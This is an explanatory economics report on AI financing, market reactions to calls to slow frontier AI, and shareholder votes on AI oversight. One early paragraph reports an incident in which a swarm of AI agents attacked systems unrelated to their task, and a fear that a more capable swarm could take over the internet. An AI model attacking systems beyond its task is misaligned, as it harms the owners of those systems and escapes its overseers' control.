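This restraint was fairly weak, though. CoreWeave expects about $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits within three months, and plans to pay for most of its 2027 spending with similar prepayments and money from hardware partners such as Nvidia. Banks and Blackstone agreed to the $63 billion Broadcom deal during the sell-off. When ordinary lenders held back, part of the funding shifted to customers who wanted more computing power and suppliers who wanted to sell more chips, and neither group has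 much interest in slowing down.

### Fewer data centres and slower progress

Building fewer data centres would probably slow improvements in AI models eventually. Tom Brown, who runs Anthropic's computing operations, has called computing power "very clearly the bottleneck for all of our progress". But Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months in advance, so a bank's refusal to lend in December 2026 may not affect the company's research until 2028.

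The effect might also be smaller than the cut in construction. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic expected to have more than 3.5 gigawatts of computing power in 2026 and aimed to double that in 2027. If only half of the planned addition arrived, Anthropic's computing power would still grow by 50%. Anthropic can also do more with the chips it has. Opus 5.5 costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5, partly because it is more efficient and partly because its price is lower.

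A developer that ran short of computing power would have to choose between its customers and its researchers. Fixed bills are a reason to put customers first, because customers bring in money straight away. Research could then slow down more than sales. But a company that feared losing its lead might instead limit customers' use to finish training its next model.

Governments and voters can also restrict construction. Freedom Bunker reports that only one of 45 ballot measures on data centres in November had the result the industry wanted. AI developers could still train models on existing chips, and the owners of those chips could charge more. A rule that limited training directly would slow progress sooner, but Anthropic would still have to pay for its $110 billion contract with Amazon and most of its other bills.

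## How share prices moved on news that AI might slow

On Saturday 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the AI industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed over the weekend. When the US stock market opened on Monday, investors sold shares in the companies that make AI chips and bought shares in several of the companies that use them.

### What Amodei proposed

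In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was a serious incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked systems unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

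The essay sets out three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so they could check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic immediately committed to this step. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

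Under Amodei's proposal, companies would keep training models but spend more time making them safe, and progress would "still seem fast". He argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with the call for pacing and said OpenAI would also let in outside evaluators. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither endorsed the full plan. Musk later said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

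### Who gained and who lost on Monday

The table shows the main moves on 14 September. The closing figures for individual companies come from AP's *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier*, and those for the chip and software indexes come from RTTNews' *U.S. Stocks Pare Early Losses But Still Close Mostly Lower* (2026). The morning figures come from Roytburg's *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (2026).

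| Share or index | Change | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −3.4% | Close |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index (chip companies) | −5.9% | Close |
| SoftBank (a major OpenAI investor) | −10.7% | Close, Tokyo |
| SpaceX | −2% | Close |
| Amazon | −1.6% | Morning |
| Meta | +1.4% | Morning |
| Microsoft | +1.6% | Morning |
| Alphabet | almost +2% | Morning |
| Dow Jones U.S. Software Index | +3.3% | Close |
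| S&P 500 | −0.5% | Close |

Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) reports that the communication services sector closed 2.8% higher. Alphabet and Meta are both in that sector, so they probably kept their gains.

Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, explained the split to Roytburg. Nvidia and CoreWeave need their customers to keep building. If progress slows, Microsoft, Amazon and Google can stop adding data centres and profit from those they already have. Luria compared this to Amazon after the pandemic, when it built fewer warehouses and its cash flow surged because it kept using the old ones.

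The relevant measure is free cash flow, the cash a business generates minus its capital expenditure. Suppose a cloud company generates 100 in cash a year and spends 80 on data centres, leaving 20. If it cuts that spending to 40 and the cash it generates slips to 95, it has 55 left. Its suppliers receive 40 less, and much of the money spent on an AI data centre goes on chips.

David Wagner, a fund manager at Aptus Capital Advisors, thought a slowdown was in some ways what investors wanted. He argued that lower capital expenditure would reduce profits but probably improve free cash flow, according to 김, in *뉴욕증시, AI 감속론에 반도체주 급락…3대 지수 동반 하락*.

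The technology analyst Dan Ives disagreed that spending was in danger. If OpenAI and Anthropic slowed, Ives wrote, then Meta, software companies and other model developers could use the time to catch up. China wasn't slowing either, and the Chinese developer Z.AI had just raised another $5 billion.

Both accounts predict a rise in Meta's shares. They differ over chips, because chip orders would hold up if everyone else was racing to catch up. The day's prices fit Luria's account better on chips. Amazon's share price fits it badly, though rising fuel prices may also have affected Amazon's shares because the company runs a huge delivery business.

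Software shares rose because investors had been selling them out of fear that AI would take the companies' customers, and a slower AI industry would reduce that threat. Adobe rose 5.3%, and Autodesk, which makes design software, rose 7.8%.

### The event-study method

Nvidia's 3.4% fall includes whatever the whole market did that day. Economists use an event study to remove that part:

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

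The expected return is the market's move multiplied by the share's beta, which measures how strongly the share usually responds to the market. A share with a beta of 1.8 normally falls 1.8% when the market falls 1%. The full method also adds a small constant, which hardly matters for a single day. Researchers estimate beta from the months before the event, but the next table instead assumes round values of 1.8 for Nvidia and 1.1 for Alphabet. The 9:45 a.m. prices come from Reuters' *Nasdaq drags on Wall St as AI slowdown fears hammer Nvidia, chipmakers* (2026).

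| | Actual return | S&P 500 | Expected return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 9:45 a.m. | −3.2% | −0.64% | −1.2% | −2.0% |
| Alphabet, 9:45 a.m. | about +2% | −0.64% | −0.7% | about +2.7% |
| Nvidia, close | −3.4% | −0.48% | −0.9% | −2.5% |

Different betas would change these results only slightly, because the market moved so little. With a beta of 1, Nvidia's abnormal return at the close would be −2.9%.

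Nvidia's abnormal return of −2.5% needs to be compared with how its shares move on ordinary days. If its daily abnormal return has a standard deviation of 2%, which is plausible for such a volatile share, researchers would usually want to see a move of about 4% before ruling out chance. Nvidia's fall alone is therefore weak evidence. The chip index is better evidence because its abnormal return, calculated with the same beta, was about −5%, and an index of many companies averages out much of the random movement in any single share.

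Concentration creates another problem for the method, because the S&P 500 is meant to represent the rest of the market, but AI firms make up a large part of it. The technology sector fell 1.67% and accounted for almost 40% of the index, so it lowered the index by nearly 0.7 percentage points. The index as a whole fell by less than that, so the other sectors together rose by about 0.3%. Measured against those sectors, Nvidia's abnormal return would be close to −4%.

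### Oil, bond yields and the Federal Reserve

An event study removes the market's general movement, but it can't separate two pieces of news that arrive together. That Monday there were several:

- Brent crude, the main international oil price, rose above $108 a barrel in the morning, after an attack had shut an important Saudi pipeline.
- The yield on ten-year US government bonds touched 5% for the first time since 2023.
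- Traders saw a 90% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates on Wednesday, according to The Business Times' *US stocks*.
- Altman had said that OpenAI would probably not list its shares until 2027, which hurt SoftBank.
- Microsoft had published principles that limit its own development of advanced AI.

A small rise in bond yields can noticeably lower the price of growth shares. In the earlier example of a $100 share whose payout grows 6% a year, raising the required return from 8% to 8.04% cuts the price to about $98. The ten-year yield rose 0.04 percentage points between late Friday and its Monday peak. The 2% fall this implies would account for most of Nvidia's abnormal return.

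But the yield then fell back almost to where it had started, and Nvidia's shares did not recover. Oil also lost most of its gain during the day. RTTNews writes that the market largely followed the oil price. This looks right for the main indexes, since the Nasdaq Composite cut its loss from 1.3% to 0.6% as oil fell. But the chip index was down about 6% in the first minutes of trading and still down 5.9% at the close. Higher oil prices and interest rates also don't explain why software shares would jump. The calls for a slowdown were probably the main cause of the split between chips and software, but only one of several causes of the fall in the whole index.

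Nvidia's shares also fell on 22 October, a day without such calls. They lost 4.4% and the S&P 500 lost 1.2%, as investors worried about high share prices and the cost of borrowing to build data centres, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sharp drops for AI stocks overwhelm markets worldwide as oil prices jump* (2026). Nvidia's abnormal return was about −2.2%, nearly the same as on 14 September. Falls of that size were not rare in the autumn of 2026.

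### DeepSeek and the November elections

The largest shock to Nvidia came from news that AI might advance more cheaply. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones. DeepSeek had said that the final training run for the earlier model on which R1 was based cost under $6 million. On 27 January, Nvidia fell 17% and lost nearly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. The S&P 500 fell about 1.5%, so Nvidia's abnormal return, calculated with the same beta, was around −14%, more than five times as large as after Amodei's essay.

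The cloud companies split that day too. Meta rose nearly 2% and Amazon barely moved, while Microsoft fell 2% and Alphabet 4%.

DeepSeek's news suggested that more companies could build capable models sooner, while Amodei's essay suggested that the leaders might take longer. Chip shares fell both times because investors feared that customers would order fewer chips. Nvidia's share price is therefore a poor guide to whether investors want AI to speed up or slow down. Investors were wrong about the orders, at least for the next two years, since the hyperscalers spent far more than before.

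After the US elections of 3 November 2026, the technology sector had its largest one-day drop in over six years. It was larger than any daily drop in the tariff sell-off of April 2025, when the sector lost almost 7% in one session. Technology makes up more than 35% of the S&P 500, so a 7% fall in the sector by itself takes about 2.5% off the index, roughly five times what the index lost on 14 September.

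Voters had also gone against the industry on nearly all the data-centre ballot measures. Local limits on construction threaten chip orders more directly than an essay does, and companies can't ignore them when competition gets tougher. The comparison suggests that investors fear binding rules much more than executives' promises. It isn't conclusive, because the elections also decided who would control Congress, and investors were already nervous about AI companies' debts.

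### Why a joint slowdown can pay when a lone one does not

Luria doubted that anyone was really slowing down, since no developer had announced a moratorium on training. He called it an all-or-nothing game in which either everybody races or everybody agrees to slow.

Suppose two developers, A and B, share a market in which customers spend 200 a year. A developer that races spends 60 on training its next model, and one that slows down spends 30. If both do the same, each sells 100. If only one slows down, it loses half its sales to the other. Both spend all their training money on chips.

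| | A's profit | B's profit | Chip sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 40 | 40 | 120 |
| Only A slows | 20 | 90 | 90 |
| Only B slows | 90 | 20 | 90 |
| Both slow | 70 | 70 | 60 |

Both developers would earn more if they both slowed down. But each does better by racing whatever the other does, earning 40 instead of 20 if the other races and 90 instead of 70 if the other slows. Without an agreement, they both race and earn 40. An agreement to slow down would help the developers but halve their chip supplier's sales, much as Nvidia's shares fell while Alphabet's rose.

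A penalty of more than 20 for racing would make slowing down the better choice in every case. Somebody would have to detect the racing first, which is one purpose of Amodei's evaluators. Amodei argues that developers can coordinate their pacing without losing their commercial advantage, and the table shows how that could be true.

However, the gain from a joint slowdown depends on customers continuing to spend. If slower progress cut each developer's sales by more than 30%, from 100 to below 70, both would earn less from a joint slowdown than from a race. Anthropic's investors are paying for very fast growth, so a drop that large could easily happen. A third developer that kept racing could also take customers from both, which is the danger Ives described.

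Agreements between competitors to hold back their products can also break competition law. Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he argues that companies should set standards voluntarily in the meantime.

Governments gave little help at first. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump said "whoever wins AI wins" and that China's state-run Global Times dismissed the plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

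### What the price moves say about incentives

A share price reacts to how much an event would cost and to how likely investors think it is:

price change = change in probability × loss if it happens

A 2.5% fall in Nvidia's share price could mean that investors thought a real slowdown had become 5 percentage points more likely and would halve the company's value. It could equally mean that they thought a slowdown had become 25 points more likely and would reduce that value by 10%. Because the price change alone is consistent with both, the modest fall on 14 September doesn't show how much value Nvidia would lose in an actual slowdown.

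Investors also changed their minds quickly. The Straits Times' *Nasdaq notches record-high close, AI optimism reignites and US Treasury yields retreat* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq Composite closed at a record 27,122 on 21 September. That was 3% above its level before the essay. Perhaps investors had decided that Luria was right and no slowdown was coming, but oil prices and bond yields had also fallen.

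The direction of the moves is more informative than their size. It shows that chip suppliers' shareholders expected to lose from a slowdown, while shareholders of some cloud companies expected to gain. Interests within the AI industry therefore differ, though people often speak as if all of it wanted the same thing.

The price moves are much weaker evidence about the people who decide whether to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares in September, so Altman and Amodei had no market price for their own companies to watch. SpaceX's shares did fall, but Musk holds most of its ten-vote shares. Investors' gains don't necessarily change what a company does, either. Alphabet's shareholders seemed to welcome the idea of a slower industry, but Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).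 This fits the two-developer example, in which a company can profit from a joint slowdown but still race without one.

### What the companies have done since September

Anthropic also kept releasing models. It released Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The company's outside evaluators have begun work, and in October it agreed to an assessment by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

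The clearest slowdown so far came on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) again rejects a stop or pause as infeasible and undesirable, but asks for laws that would limit the speed of self-improvement. Anthropic also delayed the start of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model from November to January, and will wait longer if its safety work isn't ready. It has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

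Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls 14 days hopelessly short. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models lie ahead before AI reaches a critical level. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days, while six under the proposed law would add 360 to 540 days, which is much closer to the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

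Amodei calls the six-week training delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* replies that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original date or the new one. That is a fair objection to a promise made by one company alone, although outside evaluators could eventually answer it.

Anthropic was publicly traded by then, and its shares rose about 8% in early trading that day. But funds that track MSCI's indexes had to buy the shares by the close, and part of the news was five weeks old because Anthropic had mentioned the training delay in its October prospectus. The rise therefore doesn't show that investors reward a developer for slowing down unilaterally. Salesforce, Workday and Adobe fell during the day, apparently because Amodei had written in the essay that Anthropic was replacing outside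 software with its own.

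## Do diversified shareholders ask AI firms to slow down?

Investors who hold nearly every company, known as diversified or universal owners, bear much of the harm that one company does to the others. For example, a saver with a total-market fund owned Anthropic, Salesforce, Workday and Adobe on 30 November, when Anthropic's shares rose and those of the other three fell. Diversified owners may therefore want an AI firm to be more careful than its own profits would justify. They can vote on shareholder proposals, but most of the AI proposals they voted on at Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft from 2024 to 2026 were requests for reports.

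### The case for caution

Suppose a developer can race to release a new model. Racing earns it 10, but costs its rival 8 and the rest of the market 5.

| Investor | Racer | Rival | Rest of the market | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owns only the racer | +10 | 0 | 0 | +10 |
| Owns everything equally | +10 | −8 | −5 | −3 |

If these figures were in billions of dollars, Norway's state fund, which owns about 1.5% of every listed company, would gain $150 million on the racer and lose $195 million on the others. The result depends on how evenly an investor's money is spread. An investor with 2% of the racer and 1% of every other company would gain overall.

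The cost to the rest of the market could be just a risk of loss. If racing makes a disaster one percentage point more likely, and the disaster would destroy half of a market worth 1,000, the expected loss is 5.

*Systematic Stewardship* (Gordon, 2022) argues that index fund managers serve their clients by supporting shareholder proposals that reduce systematic risk, which affects the whole market at once. Diversification limits the harm to investors when a single company fails, but it doesn't protect them against systematic risk. Gordon's examples of such risk are climate change, financial instability and social instability. The argument applies to AI if an accident could spread through the economy as a banking crisis does.

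C2ES, an American climate policy organisation, makes the same argument about climate risk and cites research that attributes at least three-quarters of the variation in long-term returns to systematic risk. According to Sustainable Investor's *A new system for stewardship*, the campaign group The Shareholder Commons has filed proposals for companies to become public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside returns.

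In response to Gordon's theory, Fisch (2020) asked whether less risk would also mean lower returns, since investors earn a higher return for bearing risk. Returns would be lower for people who buy shares later, but current owners would gain at once. If the market became safer and investors required a return of 7% instead of 8%, the share in the earlier example that pays $5 next year would rise from $100 to $125. A saver close to retirement would benefit more from this rise than one who will be buying shares for another thirty years.

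### Evidence from airline fares

The theory matters in practice only if owners' wider interests affect what managers do. Economists have looked for this effect mainly in airline competition, because the same large investors own shares in most airlines.

Regulators measure a market's concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding up the results. A route split equally between two airlines scores 5,000, and a monopoly scores 10,000. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2014), in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, used a version that adds points when competitors have the same owners. If the same investors held identical stakes in both airlines, the route would score 10,000, as if the two had merged. Counting common ownership raised the score by ten times the amount that US antitrust authorities presume likely to increase market power.

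They then followed individual routes over time and found that fares rose where common ownership rose. Something else could have caused both, so Azar and colleagues also used BlackRock's 2009 purchase of another fund manager, Barclays Global Investors, which changed who owned the airlines for reasons unrelated to fares. In the version they published in 2018, they estimated that common ownership raised fares by 3% to 7%, or $9 to $21 on a $300 ticket.

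Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone disputed this in 2022. The concentration measure combines ownership with the airlines' market shares, and they argued that the link with fares came from the market shares. Azar and colleagues rejected their conclusion and their tests. The dispute is unresolved, partly because nobody has clearly shown how an index fund would get an airline to charge more.

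Later work by Azar and Xavier Vives is more relevant to AI. In *Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, they separate investors' overlapping stakes within the airline industry from their stakes across industries. More overlap within the industry was associated with higher fares, but more overlap across industries was associated with lower ones. Ownership by BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three largest index fund managers, was also associated with lower fares. This fits the theory that investors who own every company gain less from high fares, because they also own the businesses that buy the flights.

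Most large companies are now customers of AI firms. If the airline result carries over, diversified shareholders might want AI to be cheap and plentiful, which would give them little reason to ask AI firms to slow down. They would have reason to favor caution only if the damage AI might do to the other companies they own outweighed the help it gives those companies.

### What shareholders asked for in 2024

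Shareholders of American companies can put proposals to a vote at the annual meeting. Most are requests that the board may ignore even if they pass. *Investor Views on AI Oversight* (Stewart and Meng, 2025) calculates support for 15 AI proposals with and without the votes of founders, executives, directors and strategic investors. The table shows the nine proposals from 2024 at the four companies covered here.

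| Company | Request | Support | Without insiders | BlackRock in favour | Vanguard in favour | Norway's fund in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Make the audit committee responsible for AI | 7% | 19% | No | No | No |
| Alphabet | Report on AI misinformation | 18% | 46% | No | No | Yes |
| Alphabet | Human rights assessment of AI-targeted advertising | 19% | 48% | Yes | No | Unclear |
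| Meta | Report on AI misinformation | 17% | 54% | No | No | Yes |
| Meta | Human rights assessment of AI-targeted advertising | 14% | 46% | No | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Board committee on AI and human rights | 10% | 11% | No | No | No |
| Microsoft | Report on AI tools for oil and gas | 10% | 10% | No | No | No |
| Microsoft | Report on AI misinformation | 19% | 19% | No | No | Yes |
| Microsoft | Report on the sources of AI training data | 36% | 36% | No | No | No |

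(The unclear vote is one that Stewart and Meng list as a vote in favour, while also printing the fund's reason for voting against.)

European fund managers supported 77% of the 15 proposals on average, and American managers supported 30%. Both groups own much the same companies, so broad ownership alone can't explain how they vote. Managers who published reasons for voting against a proposal usually said that the company already did enough. None of them dismissed AI risk as financially unimportant.

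### The votes of 2025 and 2026

The next table comes mainly from Alphabet's *Form 8-K* (2025), Microsoft (2025), *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) and *Meta AGM Results*. The 2025 figures for Amazon come from PRI's *Human Rights Impact of AI Deployment at AMAZON.COM, INC*, and the 2026 figures come from *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote. Meta's 2025 figure also comes from Glass Lewis. The figures marked "about" are estimates that assume founders cast as many votes in 2025 as in 2026.

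| Meeting | Request | Support | Without insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet 2025 | Human rights assessment of AI-targeted advertising | 14.3% | about 43% |
| Alphabet 2025 | Report on oversight of AI data | 12.3% | about 37% |
| Alphabet 2025 | Report on discrimination by generative AI | 0.5% | about 1% |
| Meta 2025 | Report on oversight of AI data | 9.9% | about 32% |
| Amazon 2025 | Outside assessment of the board's AI oversight | 10.3% | Similar |
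| Microsoft 2025 | Report on human rights checks, including misuse by customers | 26.3% | Similar |
| Microsoft 2025 | Report on oversight of AI data | 13.4% | Similar |
| Microsoft 2025 | Report on AI tools for oil and gas | 8.8% | Similar |
| Microsoft 2025 | Report on censorship by generative AI | 0.7% | Similar |
| Alphabet 2026 | Report on oversight of AI data | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Alphabet 2026 | Report on AI misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
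| Alphabet 2026 | Report on customer data, including government use of cloud and AI | 6.0% | 18.5% |
| Alphabet 2026 | Make the audit committee responsible for AI | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Meta 2026 | Report on oversight of AI data | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Meta 2026 | Report on data protection and AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Amazon 2026 | Advisory council on AI and workers | 0.001% | Similar |

*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates support among shareholders other than insiders by assuming that every ten-vote share backed the board. The proposal on AI data won 1.51 billion of 12.37 billion votes. Without the 8.36 billion insider votes, it won 1.51 billion of 4.01 billion, or about 38%.

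None of the proposals in either table asked a company to slow training, delay a release or spend less on AI. They mainly asked for reports, and a few asked for new committees. Reports can still lead to changes.

Perhaps the closest shareholders came to asking for a slowdown was a request for Amazon to explain how it would meet its climate goals despite building data centres, since the answer might have been to build fewer. The request won 18.4% support in 2026, the highest for any AI proposal at Alphabet, Amazon or Meta that year. In 2025, the same request received 20.1% according to Glass Lewis, or 23.2% according to ICCR's *Amazon 2025 shareholder proposals* (2025).

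Support for AI proposals has fallen since 2024. Glass Lewis puts the average at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta at 21.4% in 2024, 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. The 2024 figure looks too high, because the six proposals in the first table average about 14%, but support for similar requests did fall. At Alphabet, a proposal on misinformation won 2.2 billion votes in 2024, according to Alphabet's *Form 8-K* (2024), and 1.1 billion in 2026. At Microsoft, support for a report on AI data dropped from 36% to 13% in a year.

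Changes at the companies may explain part of the fall. Alphabet set up a risk and compliance committee in October 2025, which gave investors less reason to ask that the audit committee oversee AI. Large American fund managers have also become less willing to support environmental and social proposals generally.

Norway's fund still supports some requests. At Alphabet in 2026, it voted for the proposals for reports on misinformation and on customer data, and against the other two AI proposals in the table, according to Norges Bank Investment Management. *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 40 investors had backed the customer data proposal. At Meta, the fund supported an assessment of AI and data privacy, according to The Next Web. But it opposed the 2025 proposal on Microsoft's human rights checks (Skjeseth, 2025).

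Under its voting rules, the fund does not support proposals that impose a strategy or prescribe detailed methods. It would probably not support a demand to delay the next model, however worried it was about AI.

BlackRock was Alphabet's largest disclosed outside shareholder in 2026, with about 355 million votes. A proposal for a report on AI and water use received 185 million votes in favor, so BlackRock can't have cast all its votes for it.

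Investors have had little chance to respond to the September calls for a slower pace. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta held their shareholder meetings in the spring. Microsoft meets on 8 December 2026, but shareholders normally have to file proposals about four months before the ballot papers go out, so proposals for that meeting were due before Amodei's essay. The four proposals on the ballot concern climate, human rights checks, data operations in conflict regions and separating the jobs of chair and chief executive, according to AktienCheck's *Microsoft Aktie* (2026).

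The investors who file proposals are mostly religious orders, unions, small funds and campaign groups. Those behind the human rights proposal own more than $300 million of Microsoft stock, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). Norway's fund alone held more than a hundred times that amount in June. The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, sponsored the 2024 proposal on training data, the most successful of Microsoft's three that year, according to the GeekWire article *Microsoft shareholders reject proposals to further study AI’s risks to its business*.

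### Why broad owners stay passive

Founders' extra votes are the obvious obstacle for shareholders who want AI firms to slow down. Larry Page and Sergey Brin control 52.7% of Alphabet's votes, and Mark Zuckerberg controls 60.8% of Meta's. In 2026, a proposal to give every Alphabet share equal votes won 31% of the vote, but an estimated 96% when insiders' votes are excluded. A similar proposal at Meta won 26.5%, or 85% without insiders' votes.

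Founders' voting power can't fully explain why AI proposals fail, because they also fail at Amazon and Microsoft, which don't have ten-vote shares. Even without insiders' votes, the only proposal in the tables that would have won a majority is the 2024 request for Meta to report on misinformation. Outside shareholders are much more willing to vote against founders over voting rights than over AI.

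Low fees also give index fund managers little reason to put effort into overseeing companies. Suppose a manager's funds own 8% of every company and charge 0.03% a year, and the figures in the first example are in billions of dollars. If the manager persuades the developer in that example not to race, the clients are $240 million better off, but the manager earns only an extra $72,000 a year, which isn't enough to pay one good analyst. Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst argued in 2019 that such incentives lead index fund managers to spend too little on overseeing companies and to defer too much to executives.

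Managers may also disagree with their clients. PensionBee, a pension provider, found that 45% of its customers supported the 2024 proposal for an AI committee at Amazon, according to Actuarial Post's *Shareholders of tech giants fail to address concerns over AI*. The proposal won 10% of the vote, though PensionBee's customers may not be typical savers.

The law discourages fund managers who want to act. Law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock stress that corporate law focuses on the value of each company separately. Gordon (2023) replies that law and practice have already moved beyond this, but admits that present institutions and politics limit how deeply fund managers can get involved.

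In 2024, a Delaware court dismissed a case brought by James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder who argued that the company's directors should consider the harm Meta did to the rest of diversified investors' portfolios. The judge reasoned that Meta's directors owe their duties to shareholders as owners of Meta.

US securities rules are a second obstacle. A fund manager that holds more than 5% of a company's shares can use a short disclosure form only if it doesn't try to influence control of the company. In February 2025, SEC staff warned that a manager could lose this right by pressing a company to adopt a policy and threatening to vote against its directors. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly stopped meeting with companies while they studied the change.

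Competition law may be the greatest danger for an asset manager that asks several developers to slow down together. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, accusing them of using their stakes in coal companies to reduce output. To keep his theory clear of this problem, Gordon argues that reducing systematic risk prevents harm to workers and consumers as well as shareholders, whereas softer competition benefits shareholders at consumers' expense. A joint AI slowdown could do both, by preventing accidents and keeping prices high.

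Companies are also allowed to leave proposals out of the vote if they deal with ordinary business or interfere too closely with management, and a request to delay a model might well count as either. The SEC stopped reviewing most such decisions in the 2026 season. None of the seven proposals Amazon tried to exclude that year reached shareholders, compared with four of the twelve it tried to exclude in 2025. In September 2026, the SEC's chair proposed ending the agency's oversight of the process altogether, according to CNA's *Microsoft to keep shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (2026).

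But the most important reason may be that broad owners expect to profit from AI. *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026), which examines how investors handle AI risks, describes the world's largest investors as betting heavily on the technology. In the first example, the owner of everything loses only if racing costs the rest of the market more than 2. If the new model instead made other companies more productive and they gained 5, that owner would gain 7.

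Broad ownership also reduces what a shareholder gains from a joint slowdown. In the earlier example, the two developers earned 60 more by slowing down together, but their chip supplier lost 60 in sales. A fund that owned all three would gain only what the supplier saved by making fewer chips.

### Whether share prices reflect the risk of extinction

The diversified-owner argument assumes that the harm lowers the value of the owner's portfolio. Human extinction, the worst outcome people fear from AI, would not be an ordinary portfolio loss, because no shareholders would be left to bear it.

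Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone. If it doesn't, a reckless developer's shares will pay 120 and a careful one's 100. The risk lowers the expected payments to 108 and 90, but the reckless developer's shares still pay a fifth more. An investor who sells them to buy the careful developer's shares or government bonds gains no protection, because every asset is worthless if nobody survives. A small investor's choice also has almost no effect on the risk.

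Investors could respond by saving less and spending more now, which would lower all share prices. If investors added a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction to the 8% return they require on that $100 share, its price would drop to $98. A 0.5% chance would lower it to $91. Shares move that much for many other reasons, so the fall might be hard to notice.

A 1% chance of human extinction would take only about $1,000 off the expected value of a $100,000 portfolio, but people value their lives far more highly than that. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Charles Jones, 2025) uses standard estimates of what Americans will pay to reduce their risk of death. These imply that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth more than a year's GDP per person, which is over $80,000. A fund manager who considered only the portfolio would therefore miss nearly all of the harm.

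Jones also worked out how much risk people should accept in exchange for growth, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest example, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly chance of extinction. People should continue for as long as:

growth rate ÷ yearly risk > value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption

The left side is 10. For Americans today, Jones puts the right side at about 6, and it rises as people grow richer, because they have more to lose and need extra money less. When they should stop using AI depends heavily on how quickly it rises. Under one common assumption about how much people enjoy extra consumption, they should stop after 40 years, when consumption would be 55 times higher and the total chance of extinction about one in three. If that enjoyment fades faster as people grow richer, they should stop after four or five years, with consumption up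 57% and a total risk of about 4%.

On this reasoning, the wealthy households that own most shares should be more cautious than other people. But Jones finds that people would accept much more risk if AI also lengthened their lives. Someone who cared only about their expected years of life, and thought AI would extend their remaining years from 40 to 80, would break even at a 50% chance of immediate death. The acceptable risk would be far lower if the calculation counted future generations.

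Interest rates may reveal investors' expectations better than share prices do. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in *AGI and the EMH* (2023) that people save less if they expect to be much richer or dead, so either expectation should raise long-term, inflation-adjusted interest rates. Because rates were low at the time, they concluded that markets expected neither outcome within about thirty years.

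Interest rates have risen since, but inflation and government borrowing also raise rates, so the rise doesn't show which outcome investors now expect, if either. Even an investor who is sure of disaster may not bet on it, because the bet pays only if other investors come to agree early enough for the investor to spend the winnings.

Fear of AI could raise the price of AI shares. Andrew Chen suggests in *Hedging the AI Singularity* (2025) that investors may buy them as insurance against a future in which they lose income to AI but AI firms thrive. The small fall in the S&P 500 after Amodei's warning in September is therefore poor evidence of how dangerous investors think AI is.

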